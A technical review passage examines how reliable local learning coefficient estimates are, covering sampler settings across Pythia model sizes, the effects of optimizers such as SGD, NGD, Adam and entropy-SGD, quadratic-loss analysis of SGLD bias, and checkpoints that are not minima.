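An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears because each fit covers only the part of training where the points lie close to a line. λ̂ and the number of values also both tend to rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The fits therefore don't show that λ̂ predicts compressibility better than the training step does. A harder test would compare models that had trained for equally long but differed in λ̂.

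The fits may not have the predicted form. Under the formula, the number of bits should rise linearly with λ. The paper's introduction describes the fit this way, but its results section describes the number of possible values, which doubles with each extra bit, as rising linearly with λ. The two forms are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

The magnitudes don't match. With a threshold of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so a λ̂ of 300 would imply about 0.00000004 bits per weight for the largest model. Even the maximum possible λ, d/2, would imply only half a bit per weight. The results support the direction of the relation, but not using the formula to calculate how many bits a model needs.

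Urdshals and colleagues call the correlation an independent check on the estimates. It is independent in that rounding uses no sampler, but it resembles the LLC estimator because both methods change all the weights slightly and use the resulting rise in loss. For a quadratic loss and roughly random rounding errors, the rise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. λ̂ is also proportional to the trace if the curvatures are well below γ/nβ, which is 10 at their settings. Curvature could therefore make λ̂ and compressibility change together even if the volume exponent stayed the same.

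### Larger models need different sampler settings

Ideally, a comparison across model sizes would change only the model. This is difficult because a sampler becomes unstable when its step size is too large for the steepest direction in the loss. Lau and colleagues found that larger models tend to need smaller steps, and say that one must tune the settings separately for each size. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for all the Pythia models but changed the step size and chain length.

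| Pythia models | Step size | Steps per chain | Step size × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 31M, 70M | 0.0003 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 160M, 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 0.003 |
| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 0.0003 |

In plain SGLD, the distance noise can move a weight grows with the square root of the last column, until the pull towards the trained weights balances the noise. By this measure, the sampler could move a weight about 26 times as far in the smallest model as in the largest. The sampler used for Pythia also adapts each weight's step size to its gradients, so the real difference may be smaller or larger.

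Smaller steps need longer chains. Furman and Lau lengthened their chains for large DLNs, but the chains for large Pythia models were shorter. Computing time is a likely reason, since a single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. In the DLN tests, chains that had not settled gave estimates that were too low. The same error in the large Pythia models could hide a rise in λ with size.

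Another problem is that the shared temperature puts a ceiling on λ̂, as it did in the small language model. With nβ = 30 and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 325 at any model size. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for all these models, although the largest has almost 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. A λ̂ of 200 means that the perturbations raise the loss by 6.7 on average, so the perturbed models have lost most of what they learned.

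Estimates from different studies are even harder to compare. As in the grokking experiments, directions whose curvature is well below γ/nβ add little to λ̂. Ji and colleagues used an nβ of 1.77 and a γ of 0.1 for the whole of Pythia-1B, so γ/nβ was about 0.06. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used an nβ of 300 and a γ of 50,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, so γ/nβ was about 167. That study calculated susceptibilities, not LLCs, but if an LLC were estimated with the same settings, most of the directions that contribute to Ji and colleagues' estimate would add little to it. The losses in the two studies also differ in scale.

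The problem arises even within one model. When Ji and colleagues moved from sampling one attention head to sampling all of Pythia-1B, they cut the step size by a factor of five and increased γ by a factor of about eight. A difference between the head and whole-model estimates therefore partly reflects these changes.

### Which size trends survive this objection?

Sampler settings don't affect the trends with depth and width in the exact calculations, because those calculations use no sampler. The estimates for deep linear networks used settings that changed with model size, but they are still credible because Furman and Lau, and later Hitchcock and Hoogland, checked them against known values.

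Changes in settings also cannot explain why λ̂ rises during training in the Pythia models, since each model kept the same settings throughout. The rise is smooth in the models with at least 160 million parameters, but not in the three smaller ones. Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints only within a model and assume that the temperature does not distort these comparisons. Fixed settings can still suit some checkpoints better than others, for example if the loss becomes steeper during training.

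The differences in λ̂ between Pythia models don't hold in general. An effect of size would be easiest to detect within the three pairs of models that shared both step size and chain length (31M with 70M, 160M with 410M, and 1B with 1.4B). Urdshals and colleagues draw no conclusion about size from these pairs. It would take longer chains and several temperatures to show whether any gap within a pair comes from the models themselves.

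## Do the optimizer and its settings change the coefficient?

Comparing optimizers avoids the main difficulty of comparing model sizes, because the architecture and data stay the same and so the sampler's settings can too. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD computes the gradient on a batch of examples, multiplies it by a learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With momentum, it also repeats a fraction of its previous step. The learning rate, batch size and momentum don't appear in the loss, but they can influence which of many low-loss solutions a network reaches. Researchers call this implicit regularization, and Lau and colleagues tested whether it lowers the LLC.

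### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In each set of runs, they varied one setting and used five random seeds per value.

| Varied setting | Values | Learning rate | Batch size | Momentum | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | – | 512 | 0 | 30,000 |
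| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, … 1,024 | 0.01 | – | 0 | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0, 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 | 0.05 | 512 | – | 20,000 |
| L2 penalty | 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | 0.0005 | 512 | 0.9 | 15,000 |
| L2 penalty | Same | 0.001 | 512 | 0 | 50,000 |

λ̂ was lower with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum, and test accuracy was higher in the same cases. The training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it could not tell the networks apart. When Lau and colleagues repeated the first two sets with a momentum of 0.9, they found much the same pattern. They plot λ̂ with 95% confidence intervals but give no values in the text, so the direction of these effects is better documented than their size.

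Learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect the noise in SGD's steps. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) approximates the covariance of this noise as the Hessian multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. Momentum of 0.9 acts like a learning rate 10 times higher, because each gradient eventually counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. By this measure, the noise varies by a factor of 40 in the learning-rate runs, 64 in the batch-size runs and 10 in the momentum runs. Because all three sets of runs vary the same noise, their agreement is weaker support than three unrelated results would be.

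Hennick and De Baerdemacker got a different result with fully connected networks on MNIST, finding relatively little correlation between λ̂ and the learning rate. λ̂ did correlate with the batch size, which they attribute to the estimator. That would make sense if their sampler used the training batch size m and the factor m/log m, which is about 6 for batches of 16 and 148 for batches of 1,024. This effect can't explain the ResNet18 result, because Lau and colleagues always sampled with minibatches of 2,048.

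Hennick and De Baerdemacker found no learning-rate effect on MNIST, but this is also weak evidence against the ResNet18 trend. They used one chain of 400 steps per estimate and discarded no burn-in, which could hide a real difference between networks.

### What could lower the estimate?

Lau and colleagues set the learning rate themselves and randomized everything that the seed controls, so the learning rate caused the drop in λ̂, at least in this network and with these sampler settings. It is less clear whether λ itself dropped, because the learning rate affects curvature in several ways and λ̂ also depends on curvature, especially when the chains are too short to settle in shallow directions.

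Large learning rates make gradient descent unstable in steep basins. Near a minimum with curvature h, gradient descent multiplies its distance from the minimum by 1 − (learning rate × h) at every step. If h is above 2 divided by the learning rate, the distance grows. This limit on h is 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 at 0.2, so the higher learning rate rules out steep minima whether or not they are degenerate. This instability cannot explain the momentum runs, because a momentum of 0.9 raises the limit from 40 to 76 at their learning rate.

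The networks may also have been at different points in training. Cross-entropy loss has no minimum once the network classifies every training image correctly, because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. If the network gives the wrong classes a small total probability p on an image, the loss on that image is about p, and the curvature with respect to the network's outputs shrinks with it. Training losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 both look like zero on a plot, but the curvature can differ by a factor of ten. In the same number of steps, a network trained with a learning rate of 0.2 can reach a much lower loss than one trained with a learning rate of 0.005.

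The batch-size runs are less open to this objection because they all use the same learning rate and number of steps. The networks with the smallest batches processed far less data. In 100,000 steps, a batch size of 16 gives 32 passes through the training set, while a batch size of 1,024 gives 2,048.

Weight norm could affect all three sets. ResNet18 usually normalizes its activations after each convolution, so multiplying a convolution's weights by a constant doesn't change the output. The gradient is then perpendicular to these weights, so every SGD step increases their norm. Larger or noisier steps increase it more. Because the sampler's noise has a fixed size, it has a smaller relative effect on weights with a larger norm, so λ̂ could fall while the function and λ stay the same.

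The L2 runs are some evidence against this explanation. An L2 penalty adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which makes the weights smaller. If weight norm were the main cause, smaller weights should have raised λ̂, but λ̂ was lower under stronger penalties.

But the L2 runs have their own bias, because Lau and colleagues left the penalty out of the loss they sampled. In layers not followed by normalization, such as the last layer, training settles where the penalty balances the slope of the original loss, so the original loss would still fall if those weights grew. The sampler can follow this slope downwards, which lowers λ̂, and a stronger penalty can leave a steeper slope.

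The sampler's settings could also bias the estimates more for some networks than for others. Lau and colleagues calibrated the settings once for each set of runs, then used them for every checkpoint and every value of the training setting being varied. Some chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and the researchers removed these by hand. They say such chains were rare enough to widen the error bars without changing the curves. Removing divergent chains lowers the average and removing negative estimates raises it, so the effect on the trend would depend on how many of each kind were removed for each network, which they don't report.

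They also did not test how the settings interact. For example, the learning rate might matter less with small batches, because those already make SGD noisy.

### An optimizer designed to lower the free energy

Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced, looks for weights in a large region of low loss. Its objective is the local free energy,

F(w*) = −log ∫ exp( −nL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ) dw.

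The free energy formula for large n implies that this objective favours a lower LLC among points with equal training loss. Lau and colleagues therefore expected entropy-SGD to find minima with a lower λ̂ than SGD does.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units (1,863,690 parameters) was trained on MNIST 80 times with each optimizer. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512. After 200 epochs, the training error was below 0.01%. The estimates were around 1,000 for both optimizers, but lower for entropy-SGD, and varied little between runs. At the theoretical temperature, a λ̂ of 1,000 means that the sampler raised the loss by about 0.18 on average.

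The connection between the objective and the estimate is even closer than the large-n formula suggests. If we put an inverse temperature β in front of the loss in F, the derivative of F with respect to β is the average of nL_n(w) at that temperature. Integrating from β = 0 to β = 1 gives

F(w*) = constant + nL_n(w*) + ∫₀¹ (λ̂_β / β) dβ,

where λ̂_β is what an ideal sampler would return at inverse temperature β. Entropy-SGD thus minimizes the training loss plus a weighted total of LLC estimates at different temperatures. It should lower λ̂ even if the volume exponent doesn't change. The experiment is a useful check that the estimator responds as it should in a network with nearly two million parameters, but it says little about optimizers with other objectives.

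### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent (NGD) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which describes how much the model's predictions change in each direction of weight space. Compared with SGD, it takes longer steps in directions that barely affect the predictions. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) expected these steps to move a network out of degenerate regions and so lead to a higher LLC.

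In fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, λ̂ was higher with NGD across a range of network sizes, and so was the trace of the Hessian. The size of the gap appears only in plots. The only number reported for it is a "t-value" of 1.9⁻³¹, presumably meant as a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹, which would make chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure how large the difference is.

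Saghir and colleagues then varied how far NGD departs from SGD. The Fisher matrix can be close to singular, so their version of NGD adds a constant κ to its diagonal before inverting it. When κ is very large, the method becomes SGD with the learning rate divided by κ. As they increased the parameters that control κ, NGD's λ̂ fell. This fits their hypothesis, but a larger κ also shortens the steps, so the sweep doesn't separate the effect of step direction from the effect of step length.

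Their most informative experiment started both optimizers from the same weights. They trained a network with SGD until its loss and λ̂ had levelled off, then continued one copy with SGD and another with NGD. λ̂ often rose after the switch to NGD, while it stayed level or rose more slowly with SGD. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, λ̂ rose even though the step length hardly changed. Where the two copies behaved alike, a higher learning rate for NGD made its λ̂ rise faster and level off higher.

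As a control, they raised SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 after the split. λ̂ did not rise, which suggests that larger steps alone don't cause the increase. However, the training and validation losses both fell sharply, so the network had not been close to a minimum at the split, even though its loss curves looked flat. This undermines the explanation that NGD escapes from a highly degenerate minimum found by SGD.

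In the control, SGD reached a lower loss without such a rise in λ̂, which is also evidence that λ̂ doesn't rise with NGD simply because the loss falls further. The higher curvature of the NGD solutions remains a possible cause.

### Adam and Muon

In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's MNIST runs, Adam gave a lower λ̂ than SGD. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and they cite work that treats it as an approximate form of NGD with a diagonal Fisher matrix. If the NGD result carried over, Adam would have given a higher λ̂ than SGD.

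| Optimizer | Mean final λ̂ | Standard deviation | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 12.5 | 11.8 | 94.1% |
| Adam | 3.1 | 5.8 | 90.4% |

The lower λ̂ came with lower accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in ResNet18. But these averages cover many combinations of optimizer settings, some of which may have suited Adam badly. The wide spread also makes it hard to attribute the gap to Adam itself.

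Briefly switching optimizers barely changed the coefficient in three small language models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker took models already trained on simple children's stories and trained them for another 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Parameters | λ̂ with SGD | λ̂ with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| 15 million | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| 33 million | 39.3 | 40.0 |

The steps were few and small, so the models probably stayed close to where they started. The close agreement is therefore better evidence of how repeatable the estimates are than of where either optimizer would end up when training from scratch.

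No one appears to have published LLC estimates for networks trained with Muon, which orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, or with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The closest comparisons measure sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares three optimizers by adaptive sharpness, which accounts for the size of the weights.

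| Training | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 2.06 | 1.93 | 0.82 |
| "LDS" learning-rate schedule | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Muon finds the flattest solutions of all the optimizers when the learning rate is fixed, but the sharpest when the learning rate follows the schedule. The mean gap between training and test performance stays between 0.04 and 0.08 for all the optimizers. With a fixed learning rate, sharper networks generalize worse among those trained with the same optimizer, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69, but differences in sharpness between optimizers predict little about generalization. A ranking of optimizers by λ̂ could depend on the schedule too, so comparing, say, Adam and Muon under only one schedule would be weak evidence of how they rank in general.

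A higher learning rate does not always lead to a flatter solution. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies how the learning rate trades sharpness against weight norm in full-batch gradient descent, and finds a similar trade-off in most of its checks on other optimizers. But on a small version of MNIST, sharpness rises again at larger learning rates for Muon and Shampoo, which both transform the gradient of each weight matrix.

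*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) tries to measure the exponent itself. A dead direction is one in which small weight changes have almost no effect on the predictions. Shirodkar moves the weights a distance t along such a direction and records how the Fisher matrix's value in that direction grows. If it grows as t^(2(k−1)), the direction has order k and, taken alone, a coefficient of 1/(2k). For an ordinary quadratic direction, k = 1 and the coefficient is ½. Multiplying the loss by a constant shifts the curve on a logarithmic plot but doesn't change its slope, so the method avoids confusing curvature with the exponent.

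The optimizer affects whether this measurement is possible. Shirodkar finds that a standard optimizer can leave a deep network's dead directions too diffuse to have a clear order, while one that orthogonalizes its updates produces clean directions. The method also doesn't generally give the LLC of a whole trained network, because how the coefficients combine depends on how the directions meet.

### Does the LLC control how SGD moves?

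Hennick and De Baerdemacker also ask how the LLC affects the path of SGD late in training. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss weights are the open spaces. In ordinary diffusion, the distance R from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Obstacles slow it down, so that

R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk > 2.

They then use a relation from the physics of porous materials, d_walk = 2λ/d_s. The spectral dimension d_s describes how fast the process reaches new places, since the volume it has visited by time t grows as t^(d_s/2). In this picture, λ describes how much low-loss space there is, and d_s describes how much of it SGD can reach. They derive the bound d_s ≤ λ for small learning rates and long training.

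To test this, they measured how far the weights of language models and image classifiers moved. The displacement followed a power law in every model in their main comparison, with r² of at least 0.98. The slope of log R against log t should equal d_s/(2λ), so they calculated d_s by multiplying the slope by 2λ̂ rather than measuring it separately. For the language model with 1 million parameters, a slope of 0.33 and a λ̂ of 32 give a d_s of about 21.

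If λ̂ stays roughly constant during the measurement, any other value of λ̂ would fit the displacement equally well. The bound d_s ≤ λ then only requires the slope to be at most ½, so the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion. The good fits therefore support slow diffusion but not the claim that the LLC determines its speed. When the same model continued training with Adam, the slope was 0.57 and d_s was 36.6, above λ̂. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that their theory does not fully cover adaptive optimizers.

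Their repeated MNIST runs also show that λ̂ alone predicts little about the motion. In 50 networks trained with the same architecture and settings but different initial weights, λ̂ ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. They attribute the negative d_s values to negative LLC estimates near the start of training.

More direct evidence comes from MNIST, where they report a strong correlation between λ̂ and the total distance the weights moved for SGD but not for Adam. They suggest that Adam in effect measures distances in weight space differently. This could explain a difference in λ̂, which depends on distances through the sampler's noise and localization, but not a difference in λ, which stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates.

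The theory also predicts that, in a region where the diffusion coefficient D is roughly constant, the long-run probability of finding SGD at weights w is proportional to exp(−cL(w)/D) for some constant c. Apart from the prior, this is the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature. Since D depends on the LLC, λ, the LLC affects how strongly SGD concentrates on low-loss weights compared with a Bayesian learner.

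Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a small ReLU network from 500 random initializations to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and a Bayesian sampler landed in each. The two distributions differed before the predicted temperature correction but almost matched after it, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

This agreement is partly a result of the method. They chose the correction's free length scale by comparing the theory's predictions with the SGD results. They also started the Bayesian sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ̂, so it was unlikely to find regions that SGD had missed. SGD's solutions clustered at the lower end of the λ̂ values, but showing that SGD is biased toward a low LLC would also require knowing how common such values are among all low-loss solutions.

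## How robust are the estimates?

The optimizer comparisons kept the sampler's settings fixed, so the differences in λ̂ came from the trained networks. But the same settings can give an accurate estimate for one network and an inaccurate one for another. When the loss is quadratic, we can calculate what SGLD returns and which directions in weight space it can measure with given settings.

### What the sampler returns for a quadratic loss

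Suppose that the loss rises by ½hw² along one direction, where w is the distance from the trained weights and h is the curvature. Each SGLD step with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηs/2 and adds noise of variance η, where

s = nβh + γ

combines the loss gradient with the pull towards the trained weights. The chain starts at w = 0, so after T small steps the variance of w is (1 − e^(−ηsT))/s. The average rise in loss is ½h times this variance. Multiplying it by nβ gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

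½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · (1 − e^(−ηsT)).

In theory the contribution is ½. The pull reduces it by the factor nβh/(nβh + γ), which already mattered in the grokking experiments. A short chain reduces it further, because the direction settles only once the chain is longer than about 1/(η(nβh + γ)) steps. Solving for the curvature gives the lowest h that a chain can reach:

h ≈ (1/(ηT) − γ) / (nβ).

For the MNIST networks in their optimizer comparison, Lau and colleagues used 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100. Here 1/(ηT) is 250 and nβ is about 5,450, so the limit is (250 − 100)/5,450, or about 0.03. For ResNet18 they used 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. There 1/(ηT) is about 1,667 and nβ is about 4,620, so the limit is 0.36. In the runs with an L2 penalty, shorter chains and smaller steps raised the limit to about 2.2.

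Large steps multiply the settled contribution by 1/(1 − ηs/4), and the chain diverges when ηs reaches 4.

| | MNIST network | ResNet18, learning-rate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step size × steps | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Curvature above which a direction roughly settles | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Curvature at which the step size doubles the contribution | 37 | 2,200 |
| Curvature above which the chain diverges | 73 | 4,300 |

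Minibatch gradients add their own noise. If the covariance of this noise is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size, it doubles the sampler's noise at a curvature of about 7 in the MNIST network and 1,900 in ResNet18. Steep directions could therefore inflate the MNIST estimate at curvatures well below those where the step size alone becomes a problem.

Directions with curvature below the lower limit each still add a little to λ̂, and there may be very many of them. Lau and colleagues found a λ̂ of about 1,000 on MNIST. At their settings, 2,000 settled directions would give that value, but so would a million directions with a curvature of 0.0002, each adding about 0.001. The true λ would be 1,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

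The settings can even change which of two networks has the higher estimate. The table applies both sets of settings to two invented quadratic losses, using the average loss at the last step of the chain.

| Loss | True λ | λ̂, MNIST settings | λ̂, ResNet18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1 | 500 | 391 | 121 |
| 300 directions with curvature 10 | 150 | 173 | 150 |

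With the ResNet18 settings, the first loss appears simpler because the chain is too short for its shallow directions. Using the same settings for both losses does not prevent this.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

A direction along which the loss rises as w⁴ has zero curvature, so the quadratic formula gives it no contribution. Its true contribution is ¼, and a fully converged chain with the MNIST settings would return about 0.16. The sampler therefore captures some degeneracy that the Hessian does not, but a γ of 100 lowers the estimate below the true value.

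The loss u²v² is harder still. It is zero along both axes and has λ = ½. Its multiplicity is 2, which adds a logarithm to its volume law. Cai derives the exact average for a sampler centred on the crossing point. With nβ = 10,000 and a weak pull (γ = ¼), a perfect sampler returns about 0.43 rather than 0.5. Raising nβ to a million brings the estimate only to 0.447, and reaching 0.495 would take an nβ of about 10⁸⁵, so no realistic amount of data would remove the error.

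The quadratic formula also fails where the loss curves downwards. If nβh + γ is negative, the sampled distribution has no finite width in the quadratic approximation, and the chain moves away until the real loss curves up again. With the MNIST settings, a curvature of −0.02 is enough to cause this.

Deep linear networks may be an unusually easy case for the sampler. Furman and Lau drew their inputs from −10 to 10, which makes every nonzero curvature about 33 times what it would be with inputs of unit variance, while directions that don't change the output stay exactly flat. Trained classifiers and language models can have many directions with curvature between these extremes, so accuracy on the linear networks doesn't show that a chain is long enough for other models.

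### How a sampling run goes wrong

**Small steps or short chains** give estimates that are too low if the chain starts at a minimum, as in the linear networks, and the loss can look flat while it is still rising. Suppose ResNet18 had 10,000 directions with a curvature of 0.01. They would add about 4,900 to the estimate once the chain had settled, but only 137 by step 3,000. Over the last 300 steps, the average loss would rise by 0.003, which is easy to miss in minibatch noise. Discarding the first 90% of the chain, the procedure used for ResNet18, does not help if the last 10% has not settled either. These directions would need more than 100,000 steps to settle.

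**Large steps** raise λ̂ or make the chain diverge. With a loss of w⁴, for any step size η, a step that starts farther than 1/√(ηnβ) from the minimum overshoots and lands even farther away. Hitchcock and Hoogland collect theorems showing that samplers of this kind can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly. This applies to linear networks with two or more layers, because the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. In practice, chains often stay well short of the region where steps overshoot, and Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the question of where chains go central to explaining why the method works.

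If the pull toward the trained weights, γ, is much larger than nβh in every direction, λ̂ is proportional to the Hessian trace divided by γ, so doubling γ halves λ̂. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a log-linear relation between γ and λ̂ for a single trained network, at several step sizes, and attributes it to the growth of the volume that the sampler can explore. The quadratic formula predicts a straight line on a log-log plot when γ is this large, which may be enough to explain the relation. The paper also warns that a very small step can freeze the sampler and give a λ̂ near zero.

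If the chain finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point, λ̂ can become negative. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but each makes the sampler explore less. They prefer to keep γ small and combine smaller steps with longer chains, although their MNIST and language-model runs used a γ of 100.

Cai's experiments on u²v² show that a plausible estimate can be misleading. They started slightly away from the minimum but used the true minimum loss as the reference. As γ fell from 1 to 0.0004, the estimate stayed between 0.38 and 0.40, about 20% below the true value of ½. At γ = 100 the estimate was 0.49, close to the true value, but it was 0.33 at γ = 25 and 1.73 at γ = 400.

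Varying the step size gave a similar result. The estimate closest to ½ was 0.52, at a step size that Cai classes as severely unstable. The smallest step gave 3.3 because the chain took a long time to come down from its starting point. A small step can therefore make the estimate too high if the starting point is not a minimum.

### The acceptance-rate check and other diagnostics

The acceptance-rate check that Lau and colleagues use to set the step size comes from MALA, which accepts a move from w to w′ with probability

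min( 1, π(w′)q(w | w′) / [π(w)q(w′ | w)] ),

where π is the density it should sample and q(w′ | w) is the density of proposing w′ from w. Lau and colleagues suggest calculating this probability at about one step in twenty and aiming for an average between 0.90 and 0.95.

Their appendix gives the correction backwards, with the step size increased when the average acceptance rate is below this range and decreased when it is above. A low acceptance rate means large numerical errors, so the step should be smaller. A rate above the range leaves room for a larger step, which saves computing time. Their stated reasons, avoiding numerical error and saving steps, fit this corrected version.

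The check detects steps that are too large, but a chain that is too short can pass it even if its estimate leaves out most of λ. For a quadratic loss with many curved directions, an average between 0.90 and 0.95 means that the sum of (ηs)³ over all directions is between about 0.25 and 1. Because the terms are cubed, a direction with a tenth of the stiffness s contributes a thousandth as much to the sum. The steepest directions therefore determine the average, and the 10,000 shallow directions in the ResNet18 example would not visibly change it.

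Other researchers use the sampled losses to judge settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the losses spike, stay correlated over many steps or fail to level off, or if independent chains level off at different values. Comparing chains is a useful extra check, but chains that start from the same weights will agree with one another if they are all too short. The paper leaves the robustness of its procedure to future work.

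Some samplers fail less visibly than others. When Hitchcock and Hoogland used too large a step size on an attention head, RMSPropSGLD returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return estimates that looked plausible but were inaccurate.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrows down the sampler's settings using a deep linear network, whose LLC is known. It then measures how much each training example influences the network and compares the result with the effect of retraining without that example. The correlation with retraining changed smoothly with the settings, and the main figure uses the settings that gave the highest correlation. Retraining provides an independent check on influence measurements, but there is no comparable check for the LLC of a nonlinear network.

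Requiring numerical stability still leaves a wide choice of step sizes and chain lengths. In Lakkapragada's five experiments, the product of the two ranged from 0.02 to 2. A hundredfold difference changes how curved a direction must be for the chain to equilibrate along it, so estimates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The free energy formula and the theorem that the estimator is unbiased both require the checkpoint to be a local minimum of the loss. Otherwise, the low-loss region around it includes parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* states the same requirement for its version of the estimator, which measures regret instead of loss.

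The theory requires w* to be a minimum and to be at least as degenerate as any other minimum nearby with the same loss. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is ½ at a point on the w₂ axis away from the origin, but ¼ at the origin. If the sampler starts at such a point close to the origin, it can reach the more degenerate region, and λ̂ will fall below the LLC of its starting point.

Cai's exact formula for a sloping quadratic loss shows that, when the pull toward the trained weights is weak, unfinished training lowers λ̂ by nβ times the amount by which the loss can still decrease. If the loss can still decrease by 0.01, λ̂ falls by about 46 with the ResNet18 settings, but by only 0.3 with the nβ of 30 that is common for language models. A smaller nβ, which means a higher temperature, makes λ̂ less sensitive to unfinished training but also moves the estimate further from the volume exponent.

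Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST and ran five chains at each checkpoint, with nβ = 10,000. After the first epoch, the standard estimate was −3,161 because the sampled loss averaged 0.32 below the checkpoint's own loss of 0.79. The estimate became positive only after the eighth epoch. The table shows how the result depends on which loss one subtracts. It also includes Cai's variance estimate, which doesn't subtract a loss.

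| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the checkpoint's loss (standard) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Subtract the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Subtract the lowest loss sampled at epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance of the sampled losses | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

All three estimates use the same chains, but between epochs 40 and 100 the standard estimate rises while the estimates with the other two reference losses fall. The choice of reference loss therefore determines whether the network seems to get simpler or more complex late in training.

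The variance method's estimates also depend on the noise correction and the width of the sampled region. At epoch 40, minibatch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, and without Cai's correction the variance falls after epoch 40 instead of rising. The corrected value at epoch 40 grew from 65 to 840 when Cai made the sampled region eight times as wide. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width, so its direction was much more robust than its size. But it no longer appeared consistently when Cai removed the part of the loss changes due to the local slope, so it may not reflect the curvature or degeneracy of the landscape.

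The remedies from the earlier experiments also have drawbacks. A larger γ hides shallow directions. Sampling at right angles to the gradient, as the 2023 hackathon team did, removes the slope only at the starting point, because the gradient changes direction as the chain moves. Replacing the labels with the network's own outputs, as Furman and Lau did, is the only remedy that restores the theory's main requirement. It seems the best choice for comparing checkpoints during training, as long as the question is about the function the network computes and not its performance on the task.

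### Hessian rank and basin volume

A simpler measure of degeneracy is the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. For a smooth loss, it gives bounds on the LLC that need no sampler. Suppose that the Hessian at a minimum has rank r in a network with d parameters. Each of the r curved directions contributes ½. Along the others, the loss rises no faster than the fourth power, because a cubic term would make it fall on one side. They therefore add at most ¼ each:

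r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

For w₁²w₂⁴, the rank r is 0, the bounds on λ are 0 and ½, and the true value is ¼. When a network has millions of parameters and r is low, the bounds are too far apart to determine λ, but r/2 is still a useful lower bound.

Computed curvatures are rarely exactly zero, so calculating the rank requires a threshold. A settled SGLD chain applies a similar threshold, but a soft one: a direction with curvature γ/(nβ) counts half as much as a very steep one. If the loss is nearly quadratic, λ̂ is therefore half of a rank computed with this soft threshold. The LLC estimate provides information beyond the rank only if the sampler also measures the directions in which the loss is not quadratic.

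Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a basin directly, instead of the exponent, by measuring the distance r to its edge in random directions. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. For the language model Pythia-31M and a divergence cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimate that a random initialization has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the basin.

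They give several reasons for not using the LLC. SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle, whereas they get a reasonable estimate from a few random directions. They also call the pull towards the trained weights ad hoc. They want to compare actual volumes at realistic tolerances, rather than the exponent as the tolerance goes to zero.

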